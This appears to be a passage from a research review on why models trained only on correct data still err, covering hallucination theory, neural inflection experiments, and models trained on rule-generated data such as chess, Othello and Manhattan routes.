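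Computational difficulty is a third reason that a model trained on correct data can make errors. Suppose the training text contains requests to decrypt coded messages, each followed by the right answer. The writer used a key that the model doesn't have. If the code is secure, no efficient program can tell right decryptions from wrong ones much better than chance, so a calibrated model that attempts an answer will nearly always be wrong. In Yudkowsky's example of the two primes, too, the writer knows something that the reader cannot feasibly work out. People would also fail to decrypt the messages, though most would decline to guess.

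The remaining cause of error is a shift between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. The theorem does not cover this, because it assumes that both come from the same distribution. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, an odd choice because the riddle is old and very common. But such a shift is a likely source of new kinds of error, since a shortcut that worked throughout training may fail systematically on unfamiliar inputs, as when a model labels a cow on a beach "boat".

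Errors with a distinctive pattern are therefore most likely to come from an unsuitable model or a shift in inputs. Models also give many wrong answers about arbitrary facts and secure codes, but the proofs don't establish any pattern in those answers beyond their being guesses.

### Covering everything without overstepping

A second line of theory concerns which strings a model can produce at all, regardless of calibration. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) imagine an adversary who reveals the strings of an unknown language one by one. A "language" here is any infinite set of valid strings, such as grammatical sentences or true statements. Besides the revealed strings, the generator has only a possibly infinite list of candidate languages that includes the correct one. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces is new and valid. Kleinberg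 and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can do this for every countable list. The result surprised people in the field because Gold and Angluin had shown decades earlier that it is usually impossible to identify the language being revealed.

However, the generator may produce very little of the language. Suppose the valid strings are either all the whole numbers or all of them except one, and the adversary doesn't reveal which. A generator that always names a number larger than any it has seen will make no more errors once the examples have gone past the forbidden number, but it will never produce the smaller numbers missing from the examples. If 7 has not appeared after a million examples, it may be forbidden or may just not have come up yet, so the generator must risk either producing an invalid string or leaving out a valid one.

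Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm also avoids errors by restricting its output. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes how the algorithm arranges candidate languages that fit the examples so far into a chain, each contained in the one before, and generates from one far along the chain. Once the true language has entered the chain, every later candidate is contained in that language, so output from those candidates is valid, though it may cover only a small part of the true language.

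Kalavasis and colleagues proved that some such sacrifice is necessary. They replaced the adversary with random examples and asked for a generator that, given enough of them, produces every unseen valid string and nothing else. No such generator exists if the candidate languages are too hard to tell apart for anyone to identify the true one from examples. If one did exist, it could be used to identify the true language by checking which strings it can produce. The proof requires this check to be computable, which it is for any system that writes one token at a time. Allowing the generator to miss a finite number of valid strings doesn't help, at least if the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing.

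In many settings, a model that learns only from valid strings and tries to cover them all will therefore treat some invalid strings as valid, because nothing in its training data rules them out. The training data cannot contain this error, since every string in them is valid.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that full coverage without errors is achievable for every countable list if the data also include negative examples (strings labelled as invalid). In the example with whole numbers, labelling 7 as invalid is enough. The researchers suggest that feedback in post-training could supply these examples. Deleting every mistake from a dataset also deletes the evidence of where the boundary between valid and invalid strings lies, so labelling mistakes may teach a model more than removing them.

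These results, however, count a generator as failing if it can produce even one invalid string, however improbable. Nearly every language model fails by that standard, because the softmax gives every string some probability. More recent work uses graded standards instead. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) measures breadth by density, roughly the proportion of the language that a generator covers, and examines how much breadth is compatible with eventual validity. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi (2026) allows a generator to make infinitely many errors. Some collections of languages that no algorithm can handle with finitely many errors can be handled with infinitely many, even if those errors make up a vanishing share of the outputs. These collections are uncountable, so the result is somewhat removed from practice.

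### Abstention, and what the bounds leave open

Neither line of theory implies that every AI system must make things up. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that avoids this by combining a database of questions and answers with a calculator and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Their theorem implies that such a system must be badly calibrated as a model of text, but this would not matter to its users. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain, but grants that no model will ever answer every question correctly.

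Xu and colleagues defend a stronger sense of inevitability by constructing, for any language model, a world in which it makes infinitely many errors. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* accepts their theorem but finds its definitions too restrictive to capture hallucination in practice, partly because a model could avoid many of the wrong answers by saying "I don't know". The essay also cites a proof that the probability of hallucination can come arbitrarily close to zero with enough good data and suitable training. The two theorems are compatible because a model can make infinitely many errors and still make them very rarely.

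Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training, which could teach models to abstain, often teaches them to guess instead. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark every answer as simply right or wrong, so a guess can only raise the score, while "I don't know" always scores zero. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is, for example, more than 90% confident, and deducting nine points for a mistake. At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for abstaining. In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that current post-training also destroys the calibration that base models have. If they are right, benchmark scoring is one source of invented facts in finished products.

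Abstention helps less with grammatical errors. The trigram model could avoid its mistake only by abstaining on every sentence that contains "out of", including those it would complete correctly.

The bounds also constrain the amount of error but not its kind. The figure of 18% would be the same if the wrong birthdays were spread evenly over the year, all fell on 1 January, or matched the dates that people tend to guess. The main inequality holds even if E includes outright nonsense. Only the trigram example predicts a particular mistake, because Kalai and colleagues specified both the rule of grammar and exactly how the model falls short of it.

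## Experiments that train only on correct word forms

Inflection means changing a word's form to mark something such as tense or number, as when "walk" becomes "walked". Since the 1980s, researchers have trained neural networks to do this from lists of pairs. A network receives "walk" with "walked" and "sing" with "sang", and then has to supply the past tense of verbs missing from the list. Errors are unusually easy to trace in this setup because the list is all of the training data, a person can read through it, and its compilers intend every pair to be correct. If the network then writes "throwed", it did not copy that error from an example.

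A network that adds the regular ending to an irregular verb may have taken that ending from a correct pair such as "walk, walked", but its training list contains no errors of this kind. Psychologists have recorded children's mistakes with the same verbs for decades, so there is better evidence than usual on whether people make this error too.

### What children get wrong

Kodner and Khalifa (2022) collect children's error rates for English in *SIGMORPHON–UniMorph 2022 Shared Task 0*. Children overregularise, adding the regular ending to irregular verbs, as in "goed" and "feeled", at a rate of 8% to 10%. They over-irregularise, treating a regular verb as irregular, as in "frew" for "fried", at a rate under 0.2%. According to Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, children seldom mix the two patterns. They say "comed" or "came" but rarely the blend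 "camed", and they say "ated" only when they have mistaken "ate" for the present tense.

Adults inflect invented words differently from children, at least in experiments. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko introduced what is now called the wug test, which asks people to inflect such words. Of 86 young children who heard the invented verb "gling", 83 either said "glinged" or refused to answer, while adults readily offered "glung" and "glang". Kodner and Khalifa suggest that many adults treat the test as a game of clever analogies. Whether a network that produces "glung" looks human therefore depends on whether it is compared with adults or children.

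### The 1986 network and "membled"

David Rumelhart and James McClelland started the debate in 1986 with a small network that learned English past tenses without explicit rules. They used 506 verbs, 98 of them irregular. The network made errors that children also make, such as "catched" for "caught". Rumelhart and McClelland argued that one mechanism could handle both regular and irregular verbs.

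The network also seemed to go through the same stages as children, first getting irregular verbs right, then overregularising them, then getting them right again. But Rumelhart and McClelland had first trained it on irregular verbs alone, then added a large number of regular ones. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince pointed out in a 1988 reply that children's early vocabulary is not skewed in this way. The training schedule therefore accounted for much of the sequence.

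Pinker and Prince estimated that the network ranked the right past tense highest for only about 67% of English verbs, and many of its errors were ones people do not make. It produced the blend "ated", gave "pang" for "pinged", and turned "mail" into "membled". They concluded that people apply a rule to regular verbs and retrieve irregular ones from memory, and that any network without explicit rules would keep making such errors.

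Part of the trouble was how the 1986 network represented words. It broke each word into overlapping fragments of three sounds, and then into features of those sounds, but did not record the fragments' order. Two words of the Australian language Oykangand, "algal" and "algalgal", have exactly the same fragments, while "slit" and "silt" have none in common. The network's output was also an unordered set of features, so Rumelhart and McClelland had to recover a word by comparing the output with candidates they had picked by hand. A strange string can fit such an output about as well as the right one. "Membled" may therefore be due more to this encoding than to learning from examples in general, which later networks could test.

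### A network that reads sounds in order

Kirov and Cotterell repeated the exercise with an encoder–decoder, a design from machine translation. One network reads the sounds of the verb in order, and a second writes the past tense one sound at a time, using the first network's output. Their list had 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular. They trained on 80% of the verbs, checked progress on 10% and tested on the other 10%, so no test verb had appeared in training.

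The network got 98.9% of the regular test verbs right and 28.6% of the irregular ones. The second figure is less bad than it looks, because nothing about "throw" indicates that its past tense is "threw" when that of "show" is "showed". Several of the irregular verbs it got right, such as "retold" and "withdrew", contained a verb it had learned. All its errors on irregular verbs were overregularisations, such as "throwed".

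This case differs from the child's, however, because a child who says "throwed" has usually heard "threw" many times, whereas a network that was never trained on "threw" has no better answer than "throwed". The network's behaviour in the middle of training is closer to the child's. Its training list included "cling, clung", yet its output for "cling" went from "clinged" to "clung", then to "cling", back to "clinged" and so on for dozens of passes through the data before it settled. Individual irregular verbs waver in much the same way in children's speech. Kirov and Cotterell kept the training list constant, so changes to the list cannot explain the wavering. They did not see the larger three-stage pattern that Rumelhart and McClelland had reported.

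The regular verbs produced four errors outside the training list:

- "thin" became "thun"
- "try" became "traud"
- "drawl" became "drooled"
- "institutionalize" became "instititionalized"

Kirov and Cotterell describe the network's errors as human-like, but that seems too favourable a description of these four. "Thun" follows the pattern of "spin, spun", so it is an over-irregularisation, a mistake that children almost never make. "Drooled" changes the vowel and also adds the regular ending. Kirov and Cotterell report no blends of the "ated" type, but a slightly broader definition would include "drooled". "Instititionalized" is a copying error unrelated to tense. However, the network made only these four errors on several hundred regular verbs, and none was as odd as "membled".

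### Right forms in the wrong proportions

The next dispute was about invented verbs. These have no correct past tense, so a network's answers can differ from people's but cannot strictly be wrong. Kirov and Cotterell had compared their network's probabilities with the answers people gave for verbs such as "rife", whose past tense might be "rifed" or "rofe". The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones.

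Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same design 20 times with different random starting weights and two versions of the verb list. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones, so the earlier result had been unusually good by chance. They then trained 50 networks and pooled the answers, treating each network as one participant in the experiment. The correlation was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones.

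The networks favoured irregular forms too often. They preferred an irregular form to the regular one for four verbs, while people did so only for "chind", which they tended to leave unchanged. For "chind", the networks favoured "chound", on the model of "find, found". These forms were plausible, and after pooling, the networks produced fewer unexpected forms than people did. Strange forms appeared lower in the rankings. One network's first choice for "nold" was "nolded", with a probability of 98.7%, and its third was "neelded", with 0.04%, which is too rare to count as a new kind of error.

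The networks' answers to invented verbs were closest to people's after only ten passes through the training data, when the networks produced the correct past tense for just 6.5% of the real irregular verbs. Any adult knows those past tenses, so this is a problem for treating the networks as models of a speaker.

English is also an easy case, because its regular ending is by far the most common. A learner that copies the majority will look as if it has found the rule. German has five main plural endings, and none of them covers most nouns. McCurdy, Goldwater and Lopez (2020), in *Inflecting when there's no majority*, asked 150 German speakers for the plurals of 24 invented nouns. Half of these nouns, such as "Bral", rhymed with real words, and the rest, such as "Plaupf", did not. They gave the same nouns to 25 encoder–decoder networks, which correctly formed the plurals of 88.8% of unfamiliar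 real nouns.

| Ending | Speakers, rhyming nouns | Speakers, odd nouns | Networks, rhyming nouns | Networks, odd nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -e | 45% | 45% | 68% | 92% |
| -(e)n | 25% | 35% | 6% | 3% |
| -s | 4% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

When an invented noun sounded odd, German speakers used -(e)n and -s more often. The networks instead defaulted to -e, the most common ending among similar nouns in their training data. Every ending they produced was a real German plural ending, so I would not call this a new kind of error. It shows that a learner can learn the right patterns from correct data and still apply them where people would not.

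### Sorting the errors of two systems

All these studies concentrated on one or two languages. In *Weird Inflects but OK*, Gorman, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) examined by hand the errors that the two best systems from a 2017 inflection competition made in twelve languages. For each language, the systems had learned from 10,000 examples and were tested on 1,000. Gorman and colleagues checked each error against four classes in order and assigned it to the first that fitted.

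| Class | What went wrong | Top system | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | The reference answer was wrong or incomplete | 306 for both systems together | |
| Silly | No pattern of the language describes the error | 59 | 37 |
| Allomorphy | A real pattern of the language, applied to the wrong word | 435 | 502 |
| Spelling | The right form, but misspelled | 55 | 71 |

The researchers call errors like "membled" "silly". For the Spanish verb "atener", the top system produced "atuengáis". Some Spanish verbs change "e" to "ie" and others change "o" to "ue", but none change "e" to "ue". The runner-up cut the end off the German word for pesticide, "Schädlingsbekämpfungsmittel", producing "Schädlingsbekämpfungsmit". Hungarian had the most silly errors, with 30. Neither system made any in English, the language people had been arguing about for thirty years.

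Errors that misapplied real patterns outnumbered silly errors by about seven to one in the top system and nearly fourteen to one in the runner-up. Many of the misapplied patterns were almost unavoidable. For example, the dictionary form of a Spanish verb doesn't show whether its vowel changes, as in "negar" and "niego", or stays the same, as in "pegar" and "pego". Such facts have to be learned one at a time, like the birthdays in the proofs of Kalai and colleagues. Both systems also failed to change the vowel in "recolar", a mistake that children learning Spanish tend to make with the same class of verbs. In German, the systems overused the plural endings -(e)n and -e, as children do.

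The 306 target errors show that data assumed to be "correct by construction" can contain mistakes. Nearly nine in ten arose when software extracted inflection tables from Wiktionary. In Latin, the software stripped the marks for long vowels from the dictionary forms but left them in the inflected ones, so the systems had to guess where they belonged. In Hungarian, it labelled some nominative plurals as accusatives. Gorman and colleagues suspect that the training examples have the same faults, in which case the systems learned some of their errors in these languages from the training data. The target errors were concentrated in Latin, Hungarian and Romanian, while English had only three and Portuguese one.

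### Newer systems on the same verbs

Kodner and Khalifa made the test more like a child's situation by drawing up to 1,000 training verbs from recordings of parents talking to children. They tested three newer neural systems on 600 other verbs. The table shows the results after training on 1,000 verbs, where "nonsense" refers to forms such as "tsot" for "tested" and "crushi" for "crushed".

| | Irregular verbs given the correct regular form | Regular verbs made irregular | Regular verbs turned into nonsense |
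|---|---|---|---|
| CLUZH (Zurich) | 84% | 2.5% | 0% |
| OSU | 88% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| HeiMorph (Düsseldorf) | 77% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| Children | 8–10% | under 0.2% | no figure given |

Kodner and Khalifa conclude that all three systems overregularise as children do but make regular verbs irregular far too often. The first column shows why the raw rates should be compared with caution. Children already know many of the verbs they use, while none of the test verbs were in the systems' training data, so the systems should be expected to make more errors of every kind. The ratio between the two errors may be a fairer measure. Children overregularise at least 40 times as often as they over-irregularise. The ratio is about 55 for OSU, 33 for CLUZH and 12 for HeiMorph, so by this rough measure only HeiMorph clearly differs from children.

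The "gling" experiment allows a more direct comparison, because the children had never heard that verb either. At most 3 of the 86 children gave it an irregular past tense. CLUZH produced irregular past tenses for four of eight unfamiliar verbs ending in "-ing", including the correct "strung" for "string". OSU and HeiMorph regularised all eight, although OSU had produced "pong" as the past tense of "ping" when it had less training.

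Another reason HeiMorph provides weak evidence is that its developers added thousands of made-up word pairs to its training data. The other two systems, CLUZH and OSU, provide cleaner evidence, and both were trained on the same pairs. CLUZH builds its answer by copying, inserting, deleting or replacing the letters of the verb, and it produced no nonsense from regular verbs after 100, 500 or 1,000 training verbs. OSU generates the whole word from scratch. After 100 verbs, 5.4% of its answers for regular verbs were nonsense, and another 3.8% changed the vowel and also added the regular ending, as in "founed" for "fined". After 1,000 verbs, both rates were below 1%. These errors therefore depend on the learner's design and on how much it has learned.

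Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, using the same verbs as Kirov and Cotterell. They first checked the verb list against a dictionary and found at least one overregularisation in it, "costed" for "cost". They then corrected the list, trained 32 versions of their transformer on it and classified every error by hand.

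The transformers gave the wrong past tense for about 3% of regular verbs. In more than half of these errors, they inflected the verb as if it were irregular, and over a third were faulty copies, such as "uneashed" for "unleashed". Most of the faulty copies dropped one of two neighbouring consonants or vowels. On irregular verbs, nearly 90% of the errors were plain overregularisations, such as "seeked". Only 1.1% followed no pattern in the training list, as when "forgo" became "forgru".

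Researchers have since run the test on patterns harder than the English past tense. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025), whose title gives the result, studies a set of Spanish verb forms that share an irregular stem, though neither sound nor meaning explains why. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares more networks with 107 Spanish speakers on this pattern, again using invented verbs. As with German plurals, the networks learn a real pattern but extend it differently from people.

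Two studies of Japanese verbs come closest to showing how correct examples can cause errors. *When Irregularity Helps* (2026) describes two types of network that often drop a doubled consonant from past-tense verbs, writing "amagaketa" for "amagaketta", or insert one where none belongs. The errors are concentrated in one small group of irregular verbs. In *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), this group makes up less than 1% of the data but accounts for 30% to 43% of the remaining errors. Removing only this group from the data improved the networks' performance on new verbs more than removing all irregular verbs, including this group. Some exceptions evidently help a network learn the rest of the system, while others hinder it even though they are correct.

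Large language models are less useful here because the web pages they train on already contain regularised forms such as "throwed". *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023) found that ChatGPT fell short of people at inflecting invented words in English, German, Tamil and Turkish. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reported that both people and models sometimes gave "sungi" as the plural of the invented noun "sungus". That may be a convergent error, but the models could equally have learned it from text by people who overuse Latin plurals. The stranger mistakes in that study came from people, who typed "macumber" for "mucumbers" and replaced "fomputer" with "computer". The models did neither.

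### Which errors were convergent and which were novel

Overregularisation is the best-supported case of a convergent error in this report so far. The rule is easy to state and predicts which verbs will be inflected wrongly, and children make the same errors on the same verbs. A single erroneous "costed" among 4,039 pairs could hardly have taught the networks to overregularise, and Ma and Gao's transformers did so just as readily after the list was corrected. The resemblance does not settle the question in the original debate, which was whether children and networks share a mechanism.

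Over-irregularisation and blends are harder to classify. If the rule is "gives a regular verb an irregular past tense", then "thun" is convergent, because children do this occasionally and adults do it freely with invented verbs. Children rarely produce blends, so "founed" is unusual for a person but not unheard of. In both cases, the networks differ from people mainly in how often they make the error and on which words.

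The silly errors are the remaining candidates for novelty. "Atuengáis" is a good one, because its rule ("changes *e* to *ue*") can be stated and no Spanish verb follows it. "Membled" and "crushi" are at least as strange, but no stated rule covers them. Nobody tested people on the same items under the same conditions. Some of the odd errors resemble human ones. A basic transformer that Kodner and Khalifa used for comparison wrote "clikned" for "clinked", and people who type quickly also swap letters like that, although the network's error can't have come from typing. Under the rule "swaps two neighbouring letters", the error is convergent. The probable novel errors are therefore few. Gorman and colleagues counted 96 silly errors in 24,000 answers, or 0.4%, and some of those may have human counterparts that nobody has looked for.

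## Experiments with data generated by known rules

The inflection lists in the previous section contained a few mistakes. Researchers can avoid such mistakes by having a program write the training data from known rules. The program might play random legal moves in a board game, compute routes on a street map, or write arithmetic problems with worked solutions. Every example then follows the rules, and another program can check the model's outputs against the same rules. If the model breaks a rule, it cannot have copied that kind of error from its training data.

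The main bounds in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* are on the number of errors a model makes, whereas experiments with generated data show which rules it breaks and under what conditions. Researchers can also add known amounts of error to the data and see what changes. The main gap is that few of these studies gave people the same task.

### Correct and faulty mathematics

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. One corpus contained no mistakes at all. To find out how much probability the models still gave to mistakes, Krestnikov listed 18 wrong solutions for each problem, each with an error in a multiplication, and calculated

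share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + the sum of P(wrong) over every listed wrong solution)

A model that has fully learned the correct rule should score close to 100%. Models with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 99.7%, but the smallest models, with 3.5 million, scored 64.1%. These gave more than a third of the measured probability to solutions that never occurred in their training data. They spread it over many wrong solutions, since the correct solution got 95.1% of the probability when compared with a single typical wrong one. This looks more like the models learned multiplication incompletely than like they learned a wrong rule.

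The share covers only the listed solutions, so 99.7% is not the proportion of problems that a model would solve. The share also depends on whether the problems are new. On problems kept out of training, models trained on error-free data had a share of 80.9% at 86 million parameters and over 99% at 418 million. Part of the improvement came from the larger model's newer design, since a model with the older GPT-2 design and 413 million parameters reached only 93.1%.

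Krestnikov trained models on corpora in which every problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would choose the correct solution 50% of the time. In one corpus, the wrong solutions followed a consistent false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) as ab + c. In another, each wrong solution contained a random error.

| Parameters | No errors in the corpus | Consistent false rule | Random errors |
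|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 64.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| 12 million | 93.2% | 48.3% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 97.3% | 48.1% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 99.7% | 49.3% | 59.0% |

*Share of probability on the correct solution. The middle column includes only problems whose right and wrong solutions have the same length, because shorter solutions tend to get more probability.*

The false rule is clearly an inherited error. Models of every size gave it about half the probability, matching its frequency in the data. Making the model 25 times larger nearly eliminated the errors that came from incomplete learning but barely changed the inherited one.

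When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to correct solutions, although they made up only half of the corpus. The low figures for smaller models do not show that those models favored mistakes, because small models also assign some probability to wrong solutions when the corpus contains none. On a second corpus, where each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution, models with 12 million or more parameters favored the correct answers.

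Increasing model size did not eliminate consistent mistakes either. In another test, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which wrong answer the corpus contained, so a model could learn to predict the mistake. The correct answer's share was about 43% to 45% in models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, compared with 55% to 57% when the errors were random. Krestnikov cautions that the lower figure might reflect less confidence in the right answer rather than a shift towards the wrong one. In an exception to the general pattern, models of every size favoured the correct rule over one false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a solution. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

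The current version of Krestnikov's work withdraws several stronger claims made in the first. The first version argued that models favour correct answers because a system of correct rules is easier to compress, and that this preference grows as the false system becomes more complicated. The evidence came from comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time. If a model gives 50% probability to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones, the correct answer wins every such comparison, even though the wrong answers together are just as likely. When Krestnikov replaced one false rule with two, the success rate in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, while the correct share barely moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Krestnikov also withdrew the claims that models of every size prefer correct answers to random errors and that they slightly prefer consistent false rules to correct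 ones. The apparent preference for consistent false rules had come from the length of the solutions.

### Illegal moves in board games

Illegal moves in a board game are easier to sort into kinds than wrong multiplications, because each one breaks a known rule. In Othello, players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it captures at least one of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

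When Othello-GPT was trained on synthetic games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time. The rate was 5.17% for a version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained model. Li and colleagues also trained the model on synthetic data with a quarter of all possible games removed, then tested it on games of the missing type. The rate of illegal moves was only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

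Error rates depend heavily on the amount of training data. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) had models generate two moves in a row. A GPT-2 model made errors 76.3% of the time after training on 2,000 synthetic games, 29.0% after 2 million, and 5.2% after the full collection.

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) examines the illegal moves made by models trained on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 chess games, each written as a list of starting and ending squares. The researchers gave the models 1,000 unfinished games with the starting square of the next move, and checked whether the piece on that square could legally move to the ending square the model chose. Every illegal move falls into one of four classes.

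| Class | What is wrong with the move | 15,000 games | 50,000 games | 200,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable | No type of piece could move between these squares | under 5 | under 5 | under 5 |
| Syntax | The piece on the starting square does not move that way | 168 | 16 | 1 |
| Path obstruction | Another piece is in the way | 48 | 30 | 10 |
| Pseudo-legal | The player's own king is in check afterwards | 40 | 25 | 12 |

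Syntax errors occur when the model misidentifies the piece on the starting square and, for instance, moves a knight as if it were a bishop. To avoid them, a model has to track one piece through the game, and training on 200,000 games was enough for it to learn this. When Toshniwal and colleagues added occasional piece-type labels to the smallest training set, syntax errors fell from 168 to 20, but the other classes of error hardly changed.

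Whether a path is blocked also depends on where the other pieces are. In one example, the model moved a bishop from e4 to b7 although a pawn on c6 blocked the way. Illegal moves of this kind were longer on average than legal ones, as expected if each extra square adds another chance of missing a blocking piece.

Pseudo-legal errors take the most computation to avoid, because the model has to determine whether any enemy piece would attack the king after the move. In seven of the twelve errors in the last column, the king was in check and the model moved another piece without ending the check. In four others, the model moved a king that was not in check onto an attacked square.

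Toshniwal and colleagues suspect that models avoid obstructed paths and checks partly by imitating typical moves, without having learned a general procedure. Their other test supports this. They picked a piece for the model to move that could legally move but wasn't the one the player had moved. For the model trained on 200,000 games, syntax errors rose only from 1 to 4, but path obstructions rose from 10 to 26 and pseudo-legal errors from 12 to 49. Some of these pieces had no sensible move. In one position, the queen's only legal move put it where the opponent could capture it, and the model chose an illegal square.

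Chess players also overlook blocking pieces and leave their kings in check, particularly when they play blindfold, which is closer to the model's situation. The game records contain only legal moves, so these errors are convergent if they are classified as "leaves the king in check" or "moves through another piece". A player who can see the board seems less likely to move a knight like a bishop, but a blindfold player might do it after losing track of which piece is where.

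### Whether illegal moves disappear with scale

Larger models helped only when there was enough data. When trained on 15,000 games, Toshniwal and colleagues' largest model chose a legal square 67.8% of the time, compared with 74.0% for their smallest. When trained on 200,000 games, the largest did slightly better than the smallest, at 98.2% against 97.7%.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained models with 86 million parameters on far more games. The models trained on 8 to 16 million games, or on 10 million random ones, produced legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

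Balogh and Jelasity had chess models play Black against a program that chose its legal moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. The model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games. A model trained on 16 million games from the website Lichess did so in just under 40%, but those games started from openings in its training data. When each game began with 60 random legal moves instead, the figure rose to 86%. Each of the 24 models they tested made at least one illegal move.

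Tests against an opponent that searches for weaknesses show little about how often errors occur in ordinary use, but the Lichess model also made errors without such an opponent. When it chose the moves for both sides, with White's illegal moves corrected, Black made an illegal move in 29% of games. The rate per game can be this high even if the chance of an error at each move is small, because those chances add up over a long game.

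The training games were at most 150 moves long, and many models became extremely unreliable as soon as a game passed that length. This was most noticeable in models that had learned from large datasets to predict all the legal moves at once. The failure looks less human than the other results, because people may tire in long games but have no reason to lose their grasp of the rules at move 151. The illegal moves may still belong to familiar classes, such as leaving the king in check. But the narrower pattern of playing illegally once the game is longer than any training game is probably a novel error, and it can be used to predict exactly where the failures will start.

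Balogh and Jelasity's results also suggest that losing track of the pieces does not fully explain illegal moves. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the position of the pieces from a model's internal activity, and collected illegal moves from games in which the opponent tried to make the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. For the models trained on the largest collections by ordinary next-token prediction, only 14% to 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the board the probe read. The correct position was often available inside the model but apparently had little influence on its choice of move.

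### A street map with impossible streets

Random openings took the chess models away from familiar games, much as a roadblock takes a driver off a familiar route. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of change in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using taxi rides in Manhattan. They took the start and end points from real rides and computed valid routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" and "north". Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and some from random walks through the streets.

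All the models seemed to have learned the city's street layout. The next turn they predicted as most likely was valid nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were possible. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of the start and end pairs that were not in its training data.

Testing a single turn can miss serious mistakes about the map, because two different intersections may allow the same next turn and differ only several turns later. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared pairs of routes that reached the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The map allows the same continuations after both routes, so a model that has learned the map correctly should too. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

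Vafa and colleagues used a model trained on random walks through Manhattan to generate routes between 6,400 pairs of places, then drew a street map to fit the directions. Their method added a false street only when no real one could explain a direction. The map still contained streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers above the real streets. Random mistakes could not account for this, because a map drawn from true routes with random mistakes added at the same rate stayed much closer to Manhattan.

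They then introduced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random valid one, always leaving a way to reach the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% of routes valid | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest-route sequences average about 41 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of routes would contain at least one. About the same proportion failed, which suggests that a single detour usually caused an impossible turn.

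The training routes contained no invalid turns, so mistakes in the data cannot explain the difference between the two models. Shortest routes never go astray, so they include no examples of recovering from a detour. Random walks cover many more situations, including apparently pointless ones. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where detours ruined the games of the model trained on championship play but hardly affected the one trained on synthetic games. A model trained on correct data can therefore still be prone to errors if the data show only sensible behaviour.

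If the error is described broadly as giving a direction for which there is no street, it is convergent, because people who give directions from memory also do this. A street that runs east but is labelled "northwest" seems a better candidate for a novel error. It remains only a candidate because the study did not collect thousands of directions from people and reconstruct a map from them.

### Good predictions and nonsensical laws

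In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked what a model carries over from correct data to a new task. They simulated 10 million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions, which it did almost perfectly. They then trained it further on some correct values of the gravitational force and had it predict the rest.

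According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described the transformer's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law.

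The double cosine comes from a formula that a search program produced to summarize the transformer's poor predictions, and there is no evidence that the transformer itself computes a cosine. No physics student would propose a double cosine, and nothing in the training data contains one. Vafa and colleagues demonstrated a broader error, in which the transformer extrapolated as if a different law held in each sample. That error is probably novel for a system that predicts orbits so well, though people with little training in physics also apply different rules to similar problems.

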